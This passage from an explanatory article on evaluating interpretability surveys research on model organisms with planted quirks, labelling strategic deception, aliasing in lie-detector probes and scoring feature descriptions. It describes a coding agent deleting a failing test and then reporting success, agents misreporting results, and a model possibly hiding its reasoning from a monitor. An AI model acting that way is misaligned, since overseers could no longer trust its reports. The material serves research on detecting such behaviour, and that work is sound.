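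Random sampling outside the pool deals with the bias more directly. If judges read a random one in twenty of the documents that systems ranked between 101 and 1,000 and find three relevant ones, they can estimate that the range contains about 60, although an estimate based on only three documents is rough. This works where sampling from the whole collection would not, because the systems have already filtered out most of the irrelevant documents.

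TREC tried a version of this in 2006 on a very large web collection. Judges read a shallow pool first, and the organisers used what they learned to draw a random sample of further documents. Soboroff (2007) reports that the sample ranked the systems somewhat differently from the pool. Bias in the pool could explain the difference, but so could chance in a small sample. Voorhees advises researchers who must choose to prefer a small, fair set of judgements to a larger one that may be biased.

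### Cases that someone could find, and cases that someone could plant

Interpretability researchers build pools too, though they seldom call them that. Suppose the team in the invented case decides to collect real misreports instead of writing them. They read every session flagged by the feature, a keyword search or a language model judge, and find 100 misreports. The feature flagged 80 of these, so its recall appears to be 80%. If all three tools missed another 60 misreports, its true recall is 50%. If someone later builds a probe that catches those 60, they will count as false alarms under the key unless a person reads them. Testing a feature's description only on the texts that activate it most strongly creates a similar blind spot.

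It would be even worse to build the answer key from whatever current interpretability methods agree on, because that key would penalise a better method for finding what the others miss. Sanderson describes an attempt to evaluate search systems without judges by counting a document as relevant if many systems returned it. The resulting ranking correlated fairly well with the real one, except that the best systems ranked as poor or average. They were the best because they found relevant documents that few others did.

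Researchers can avoid searching for test cases by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, then testing whether an interpretability method can discover the behaviour. Such models, like the 20 models with secret words, are called model organisms. These tests cover only behaviours that researchers know how to plant, and planting a behaviour may leave traces that a naturally arising one would not.

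### The same quirk, planted in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters how a quirk is planted. They chose three harmless quirks: accepting eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military topics. They made 61 model organisms by planting these quirks in two small open models, OLMo2-1B and a Gemma 3 model of similar size.

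The researchers used three kinds of training data. Some organisms imitated example conversations that showed the quirk. Others trained on documents that presented the quirk as fact, such as news articles and advertisements. A third group used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply in each pair. The researchers applied each kind to a finished model, once with the quirk data alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated text mixed in, giving six methods. For the seventh, they altered part of the preference data from OLMo's original training to fit the quirk and reran that entire stage. This integrated version is closer to how a developer might instil an unwanted behaviour by accident.

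A strong quirk is easier to discover than a weak one, so a fair comparison needs organisms that show it equally often. The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared at rates within six percentage points of the integrated version. AuditBench, an existing suite of models with planted behaviours, varies the training but does not match quirk strength. The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in unrelated conversations (0.14% of replies on average) and that a language model reading ordinary output could rarely guess them. They left one group of submarine models out of the main results because its output revealed the quirk.

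They then tried four techniques. An activation oracle answered questions about activations on prompts unrelated to the quirk. Activation steering exaggerated the average difference between the organism's activations and the original model's, and a language model guessed at the quirk from the resulting text. The logit lens translates an activation from an intermediate layer into the words it would favour if it came from the final layer. The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers. SAEs gave too little usable signal to include in the main results.

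The techniques' success depended heavily on how a quirk was planted, even when the quirks were equally strong. The integrated versions were nearly always the hardest or second hardest for the oracle and for steering. Otherwise the order varied. A training method that made one quirk easy to discover could make another hard, and changing the base model sometimes changed the order again. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the cake models, so the differences between methods are probably not due to chance. The source of the data did matter, since replacing existing text about submarines with synthetic text made the quirk harder to discover at the same strength.

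Mixing in unrelated text, which earlier work recommended to make organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using the oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

The largest drop came from distillation, in which a second model learns the quirk only by imitating the first one's output. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms and 16.3% of the time in their 96 or so students, with a rate of 5.6% for students of DPO-trained organisms. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are stylistically odd and leave a trace, which students don't inherit because they are trained only on their teacher's ordinary writing. If so, the easy organisms resemble the documents with title words, in that existing methods find them through a property that the cases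 of real interest may lack.

The models in these experiments have about a billion parameters, the quirks are harmless, and even the integrated method changes only one stage of training, so the results don't establish how well any technique would work on a deceptive frontier model. Most of the strongest results also required access to the original model for comparison, which an auditor of a real model often doesn't have. The experiments do show that a technique's success rate on model organisms depends partly on how those organisms were trained. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several training methods as well as several behaviours, with distilled students as hard cases that take few resources to produce.

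### Organisms that still work as models

Two of these cake-baking model organisms show the quirk at the same rate, about 71%, but when asked an ordinary question, one replies normally and the other repeats itself. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) use this pair in *How to Train Your Model Organism* to argue that matching organisms on the strength of the quirk is not enough, because planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model.

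They propose three checks against the original model. The organism should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep its general knowledge and conversational ability. Its output should also look natural, so they test whether a language model judge can tell the organism's written reasoning from the original's, and they look for traces of the planted behaviour in activations on unrelated text.

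Published model organisms often perform worse than the models they were made from. Wang and colleagues tested 80 organisms that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. With the original model's score set to 100%, the organisms averaged 85.7% for conversation and 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss.

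Across 19 organisms from the Lottery suite, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The results of Szablewski and colleagues might suggest the opposite, since their integrated organisms were harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues then trained new organisms with biases in medical reasoning, and the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. A bias about race was more visible in organisms that had kept more medical accuracy, but a bias about gender was less visible in those that had kept more conversational ability. An unrealistic organism's score may therefore be too high or too low, so there is no simple correction for it.

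Their advice is to prefer DPO to imitation and to avoid mixing in general conversations, which made the reasoning easier to tell from the original's in all six comparisons they ran. They also recommend moving the finished organism part of the way back towards the original model by averaging the weights:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

Setting $q = 1$ leaves the organism unchanged, and lowering it to 0 removes the planted behaviour. In one organism with an age bias, medical accuracy rose and the reasoning became more natural as $q$ fell. The planted behaviour was as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, but it became too rare to be useful at 0.6 and below.

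Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between realism and interpretability. They also warn that researchers could train organisms to do well on these checks without making them more realistic in other ways.

### Why deception is hard to label

Deception is harder to label than a mention of a submarine because the label depends on why the model said something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need to evaluate a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict what the model will do.

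Much misleading behaviour isn't strategic. A stick insect fools predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be planning to mislead its owner, or may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching how the dog reacts to an obviously sceptical owner would help to tell which. The same doubt applies to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have picked up a critical tone as a habit. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely, but say that settling this would take a separate investigation.

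Role-play causes a second difficulty. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, and its reply included stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure classifies this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini intended to deceive, since novelists also write false statements without that intent. When they asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

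A prompt can also change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept saying so when questioned. A researcher might label these answers lies, because Gemini gives its real name in other contexts. But it was very hard to get the model to drop the claim, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case the answers were honest mistakes.

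An animal's beliefs are easier to infer than a language model's, because biologists know roughly what animals want. An observer who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can infer something about what it believes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in plain conversation it takes no actions apart from the statements in question.

### Ways around the labelling problem

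Researchers could ignore intent and label only statements that the model knows to be false. These are much easier to elicit, and the label would still cover every strategic lie that involves such a statement. But researchers would still have to determine what the model believes, and it remains unclear whether a line of dialogue in a role-play counts as a falsehood.

If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can confidently label the transcript deceptive. But if they label all the other transcripts honest, they will mislabel any deception the model did not write down. A detector that responds only to words about scheming could then get a perfect score against the answer key while missing every one of those cases. Smith and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less dependable as models become able to do more without it.

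Researchers can also plant a belief by training a model on documents from an imaginary world where some false claim is true, then training it to lie about that claim. They still have to verify that the model adopted the belief, and earlier work found that it sometimes doesn't, especially when the claim is implausible. Training the model to conceal the belief makes verification harder because it removes the most direct evidence. Researchers can address this by planting beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that influences the model's advice.

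Agents in realistic settings provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their statements. A coding agent that deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests passed is easier to label than a chatbot playing a spy. But realistic settings also allow more competing explanations, and such behaviour may still be a habit that training rewarded. Smith and colleagues nevertheless see promise in building detectors for some concrete behaviour of current models, which would be enough for the engineer in the invented case.

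Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can currently test it, and a developer needs evidence that the detector works before taking a costly step like halting a deployment.

### Told to lie, or lied

Even with correct labels, a probe may learn the wrong property if two properties always occur together in the training cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The model's instructions contain a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report this value truthfully if the user is an ally and report the opposite if the user is a rival.

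Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true value using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the data can't determine which of the two the probe has learned. With rivals they are always opposite. For a probe trained on allies and tested on rivals, it follows that

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

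Jayabahu trained a Gemma model by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A second probe, trained on both allies and rivals, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure did not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

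The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The instructions also state the secret value, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of it rather than something the model worked out. Still, the comparison shows that a score below chance doesn't prove the information is gone. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer who has never caught a model lying won't have.

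A related problem affects probes trained on pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. Such a probe learns to detect whether the model was told to lie, which may differ from whether it lied. If each instruction accounts for half of the cases in which the deceptive one calls for a lie, the two labels agree at the rate

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

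where each $d$ is the share of cases in which the model lies under that instruction. A Gemma model in the game obeyed both instructions perfectly, so $\gamma$ was 1 and the labels were identical. A Llama model lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.785. Only the remaining cases, about a fifth, can show which property a probe detects. To expect 25 such cases, a researcher needs 500 in total if $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 2,500 if it is 0.99. If $\gamma$ is 1, no number is enough.

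In another test, Jayabahu inserted ready-made replies that stated no value, so the data contained no lies. Probes could still distinguish the two instructions, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.95 on conversations and wordings they had not seen in training. It would therefore be a mistake to report these scores as lie detection.

Some published deception probes are also trained on inserted replies. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains their results, and one of the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 and above on separate tests of strategic deception. Those results are better evidence than a high score on the training instructions. However, researchers have used role-played insider trading for such tests, and Smith and colleagues question whether it counts as strategic deception.

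The team in the invented case could make the same mistake. If tests failed in all 100 of its misreports and passed in all 100 honest transcripts, a feature for failed tests would get a perfect score. To separate the two, the team needs all four combinations in equal numbers:

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Honest | Misreport |
| Tests failed | Misreport | Honest |

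A feature that responds only to failed tests does no better than chance on this set, and neither does one that responds only to claims of success. Agents probably rarely report a failure that didn't happen, but the set has to include such cases so that we can distinguish between the feature's possible meanings.

### What the answer key should document

For cases the team found, the key should list each tool used, the number of cases only that tool supplied, and the tool's score without those cases. It should also record how the scoring treats cases nobody read and what the team found in any random sample of them. If the team wrote its cases, as in the invented example, the key should record whether the same people picked the feature.

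For planted cases, readers need to know the base model, the training method, the source of the data, how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger, and what else the training changed. An average rate can hide a pattern in the behaviour. One Llama model in Jayabahu's game lied to rivals 46.5% of the time, but splitting that figure by the secret value showed that the model gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time.

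The key should define the target, give the evidence behind the labels, and list the cases that the team left out. If another property could explain the same labels, the key should include the number of cases that distinguish that property from the target. It should also include exact counts for each label. Jayabahu did not keep these counts for the main comparisons, and so could not calculate the uncertainty of those scores.

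## Scoring text descriptions of neurons and features

A text description of a feature is easier to check than a label of deception, because researchers can measure the feature's activity and need a judge only to decide whether the description is true of each text. A good description is true of the texts that activate the feature and no others.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an invented neuron in an image model and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" is true of exactly those three pictures. "Dog" is too narrow because it leaves out the cat, and "animal" is too broad because it is true of all six. The paper shows that 19 published evaluation methods fit this scheme. They differ in who does the judging, which inputs they use, and how they turn the judge's marks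 and the activations into a score.

### Language models as judges

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some test texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Researchers call this method simulation scoring. According to OpenAI's announcement, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

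Predicting a number for every token is slow. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection scoring, the judge reads whole texts and says which of them fit the description. In fuzzing, a variant, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge says whether the marks are on the right tokens. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $600 by detection and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation.

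They also borrowed a method from search. It treats the description as a query and the texts as documents, uses a small model to measure how similar each document is to the query, and reports an AUROC for how well similarity separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. This would cost about $50 for 100,000 features, but the scores had a rank correlation of 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing.

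A language model can also write the test texts. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a model reads the description and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The researchers run all ten through the model under study, record the feature's peak activity on each, and compare the averages for the two sets. This avoids searching a large corpus for a rare concept, but it can't reveal that a description is too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection scoring, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the description mentions only "don't", the model will write only sentences with "don't stop". The feature will be active on all of them, so the test won't show that the description omits "won't".

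### Precision and recall for a description

Each input falls into one of four groups. Let $TP$ be the number of inputs on which the description is true and the feature is active, $FP$ the number on which the description is true but the feature is inactive, $FN$ the number on which the description is false but the feature is active, and $TN$ the number of all other inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues define

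$$\text{recall} = P(\text{description true} \mid \text{feature active}) = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{description true}) = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

These names apply when the description is used to predict the feature's activity. When someone uses the feature as a detector, its activity predicts whether the concept is present, so precision and recall swap. In the invented case of the coding agent, the feature's recall of 80% is its label's precision in the terms of Oikarinen and colleagues. Published papers use both conventions, so readers can't tell from the word "precision" or "recall" alone which probability a paper measured.

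Many studies measure only precision or only recall. Asking people whether a description fits the texts on which a feature is most active measures recall in the sense above, so "animal" gets a perfect score for the pet neuron. Testing the feature on texts written from the description measures precision, so "dog" also gets a perfect score.

### A description that is ten times too broad

Suppose that a feature is active on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. Its description is true of 10,000 tokens, including all of those 1,000.

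| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description true | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Description false | 0 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The feature is inactive on nine out of ten tokens for which the description is true, yet several common scores are close to perfect. In the next table, $a_i$ is the feature's activity on token $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the description is true of that token and 0 if not. For simplicity, $a_i$ has the same value whenever the feature is active.

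| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | 1.00 |
| AUROC | share of active–inactive pairs in the right order, with ties as half | 0.995 |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac{1}{2}\left[TP/(TP+FN) + TN/(TN+FP)\right]$ | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | $(TP+TN)/(TP+FP+FN+TN)$ | 0.991 |
| Cosine similarity | $\sum a_i c_i \,/\, \sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \sum c_i^2}$ | 0.32 |
| Correlation | cosine similarity after subtracting each variable's mean | 0.31 |
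| F1 | $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ | 0.18 |
| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | 0.10 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$ | 0.10 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | $\sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})P_n$ | 0.10 |

AUPRC combines the recall $R_n$ and precision $P_n$ at each step $n$ as the threshold on the judge's marks is lowered. F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order.

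As in the search example, there are so many negative cases that the errors barely lower accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUROC. F1 and IoU exclude $TN$, so they measure the errors relative to the 1,000 correct matches. The direction of prediction matters here too, because AUROC falls from 0.995 to 0.55, barely better than guessing, if we use the feature to predict whether the description is true.

### Why a sample of top and random tokens misses the error

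Judging a million tokens is impractical, and a small random sample would contain hardly any on which the feature is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would miss both nine times out of ten. The description "Socrates" would then have perfect accuracy, as would almost any other description.

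Researchers have therefore often used top-and-random sampling, which mixes the inputs on which the feature is most active with some random ones. Suppose they take 25 of each from the million tokens above. The description is true of all 25 top tokens. Each random token has a 0.9% chance of being one of the 9,000 false matches, so the chance that none of them is a false match is

$$0.991^{25} \approx 0.80$$

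In four samples out of five, the description gets a perfect score on every measure in the table. If the sample includes one false match, F1 is still 0.98 and the correlation 0.96. Across the whole corpus, F1 is only 0.18 and the correlation 0.31. The sample scores are higher because half of the sampled tokens are active, compared with one in a thousand in the corpus.

A larger balanced sample has the same problem. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive texts. In a sample of 100 active and 100 inactive tokens from the example, the description would be wrong on about one token.

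In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Each score had been computed from ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. To measure precision, the researchers had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the description, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, then checked whether the description covered it. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but inactive in one about a Thursday.

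Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. This is only weak evidence against the score, because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1 and so varied little. Huang and colleagues also counted a neuron as active whenever its activity was above zero, whereas OpenAI had said that a score of 0.8 means the description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The descriptions may therefore be better for strong activity than an F1 of 0.56 suggests. Still, the study shows that a high score on such a sample is poor evidence about ordinary text.

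Top examples can also distort the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that when a model wrote descriptions from only the top examples, they were specific but often failed on texts where the feature was weakly active. A score based on the same kind of top examples would not reveal these failures.

### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests to find out which scores can detect bad descriptions. Both start with a correct description of a neuron and labels on the inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test removes a random half of these labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many as at the start, which imitates a description that is too broad.

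A useful score should fall in both tests. The researchers required it to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in each test. They used real neurons and probes from image and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched their descriptions perfectly.

Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. The others mostly failed on rare concepts. For a simulated neuron active on one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs labeled positive lowers AUROC by only about 0.0005. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, and would fall just as much for a neuron active on one input in a million. Every score except recall could detect the extra labels when neurons were active on more than 10% of inputs, but SAE features are usually active on far fewer.

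The researchers then tested the scores on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron represents one class. They scored every pair of neuron and candidate description and measured how well each score separated correct pairs from incorrect ones. This measure is 1 when every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one, and about 0 for guessing. The table combines these results with those of the two label tests on real neurons.

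| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were extra | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
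| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Changing the sample had a larger effect than most changes to the formula. Correlation was the best score when computed on the whole dataset, but one of the worst on top-and-random samples. The five scores that passed the tests also did best on known neurons, though F1 was hardly better than precision alone. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that final-layer neurons may differ from those deeper in a model, and that passing the tests doesn't make a score good. For example, cosine similarity passed, but it changes if we add a constant to all of a neuron's activations, even though the constant has nothing to do with the description.

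Scores that failed remain in use. The detection and fuzzing scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* are AUROCs, for instance.

### Correcting the sample

The correction for pooling also works here. The judge samples the remaining inputs at a known rate and weights the results. In the example, a judge could read 100 of the 1,000 active tokens and 1,000 of the 999,000 inactive ones. The description would be true of all 100 active tokens and about nine of the inactive ones. Each of those nine represents 999 tokens, so the judge would estimate about 9,000 false matches, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18. All three estimates are correct, although an estimate based on nine tokens is rough.

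This works only if the judge rarely makes mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether pictures showed a given concept. These workers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, a judge would wrongly accept about 129 of the 1,000 inactive tokens, far more than the nine real matches, and the estimated precision would fall below 1%.

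Several raters per picture reduce the problem, but a majority vote is the wrong way to combine them when the concept is rare. If 1% of pictures show the concept, a single "yes" from such a rater raises the probability to only 6%. Three out of three raise it to

$$\frac{0.87^3 \times 0.01}{0.87^3 \times 0.01 + 0.13^3 \times 0.99} \approx 0.75$$

The researchers combined ratings this way. They also used a cheap image model to choose which pictures to show the raters, then corrected for that choice with weights. They estimate that the two steps together cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they are all copies of one language model.

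EleutherAI instead suggests choosing harder counterexamples. Random inactive texts are easy to reject because most have nothing to do with the description. Texts that activate a feature with a similar direction are more likely to expose a description that is too broad. For the "stop" feature, these might be sentences with "stop" but without "don't" or "won't". This finds errors quickly, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary text.

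### Good scores without reading the description

The way researchers cut and mark the test texts can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their descriptions and scores. The active examples were 17 tokens long, and the website's software had cut each one around the feature's strongest activity, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91% of them.

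Chen tried answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the description. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models that were given the descriptions averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks on the inactive examples were instead placed randomly, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the models. But another rule, based only on the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969.

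The data from OpenAI's 2023 work contains a different clue, because the files list the five texts with the highest activity first for each neuron. A rule that predicts activity on those five texts and none on the rest had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 can't have used this clue because it did not see the order of the texts.

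Chen found no sign that the language models relied on the position of the marks, though few examples could have revealed such reliance, and could not determine whether they relied on the number of marks. The clues also didn't demonstrably change which features scored best. But they do make the scores themselves weaker evidence for a description, because a rule can exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.84 without using the description.

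On ordinary text cut at random points, the best rule based on position had a correlation of only 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, reached 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions contain real information. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the best result a rule can get without the description.

### Feature sensitivity

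A feature may be inactive on a text that fits its description because the description is poorly worded or because the feature itself is unreliable. To separate these causes, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it was active and had a language model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

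They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Differences between the new texts and the originals did not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature and found 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

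Only 6% of the interpretable features did this badly, but the researchers had already dropped features that were too rare to supply 15 examples and features that often became inactive when they shortened the text. For the largest SAEs, this removed 79% of the features. The remaining ones were probably simpler than average, so the result provides little evidence about rare features, which include many of those that matter for safety. Larger SAEs also had lower average sensitivity, even though they tend to score better on other measures.

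Sensitivity matters most to the release committee in the invented case, because the committee relies on the feature being inactive. The test by Tian and colleagues could reveal misreports that the feature misses if they resemble known ones, but not if their kind has never activated the feature, because the language model would have no examples to imitate.

### Polysemantic features that averages hide

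A feature is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, like the one for Socrates and Los Angeles. SAEs are supposed to produce features without this fault, and researchers usually judge an SAE by the average score of its features. Zhang and Wang object that this gives every feature equal weight although some are far more active than others. They define the dominance of feature $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of the total activity,

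$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{\lvert f_i(x) \rvert}{\sum_j \lvert f_j(x) \rvert}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activity. In a typical SAE with thousands of features, the ten that are active most often account for 7.8% of this total. An auditor who asks which features contributed to an answer will therefore meet the same few again and again.

Zhang and Wang also changed the judge's task. The judge sees the description and three texts, one each with low, medium and high activity, and has to put the texts in that order. Guessing succeeds one time in six. When the researchers made false descriptions that swapped the medium and high levels, their test scored the true description higher for all 80 artificial features, whereas yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. The false descriptions apply to exactly the same texts as the true ones, so only a test that takes the strength of activity into account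 can tell them apart.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and was absent in two of the seven types of SAE. Still, in most of the SAEs the most dominant features had slightly less clear meanings than the rest, when ideally they would have the clearest, and an average over all features would not show this.

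### When a feature is active and what it does

All of these scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the model's output. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause later parts of the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The description "full stops" would get the same score either way.

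Some features have a clear effect on a model's output but no simple description of the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in a larger Gemma model that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, so anyone filtering out low-scoring features would have lost it. Features with very different descriptions can also have nearly the same effect. Zhang and Wang describe two features in a small language model, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Adding either feature to the activations changed the model's output in nearly the same way.

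In the invented case, even a perfect description therefore doesn't show whether the feature helps cause misreports. A feature that is active on every misreport and on nothing else may help to produce them, or may only detect them. It works equally well as an alarm either way, so the engineer doesn't need to know which is true. But a developer who wants to make the agent honest by suppressing the feature does, and can find out only by suppressing it and checking whether the agent's reports change.

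## Scoring claims about the mechanism behind a behaviour

Researchers usually test a claim about a mechanism by suppressing part of the model and observing what changes. For a claim that a circuit carries out a behaviour, the obvious test is to disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. The resulting score is called faithfulness. The same circuit can get very different scores depending on how the test disables the rest of the model.

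### The circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The researchers subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

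The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, and the researchers' circuit contains 26 of them. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this signal on to heads called name movers, which copy "Mary" rather than "John" to the output. Two more heads in the circuit lower the logit of the right name, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

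To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. They left the layers between the attention layers running, although the model can't do the task without them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

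Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference when only the part in brackets is running. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the gap

$$\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$$

where a smaller gap is better. For their circuit it was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

The whole model would have a gap of zero, just as a search system that returns every document has perfect recall. A small circuit can also have a small gap while leaving out components that matter. The researchers found this when they disabled all the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which don't normally copy the right name to the output, had started doing so.

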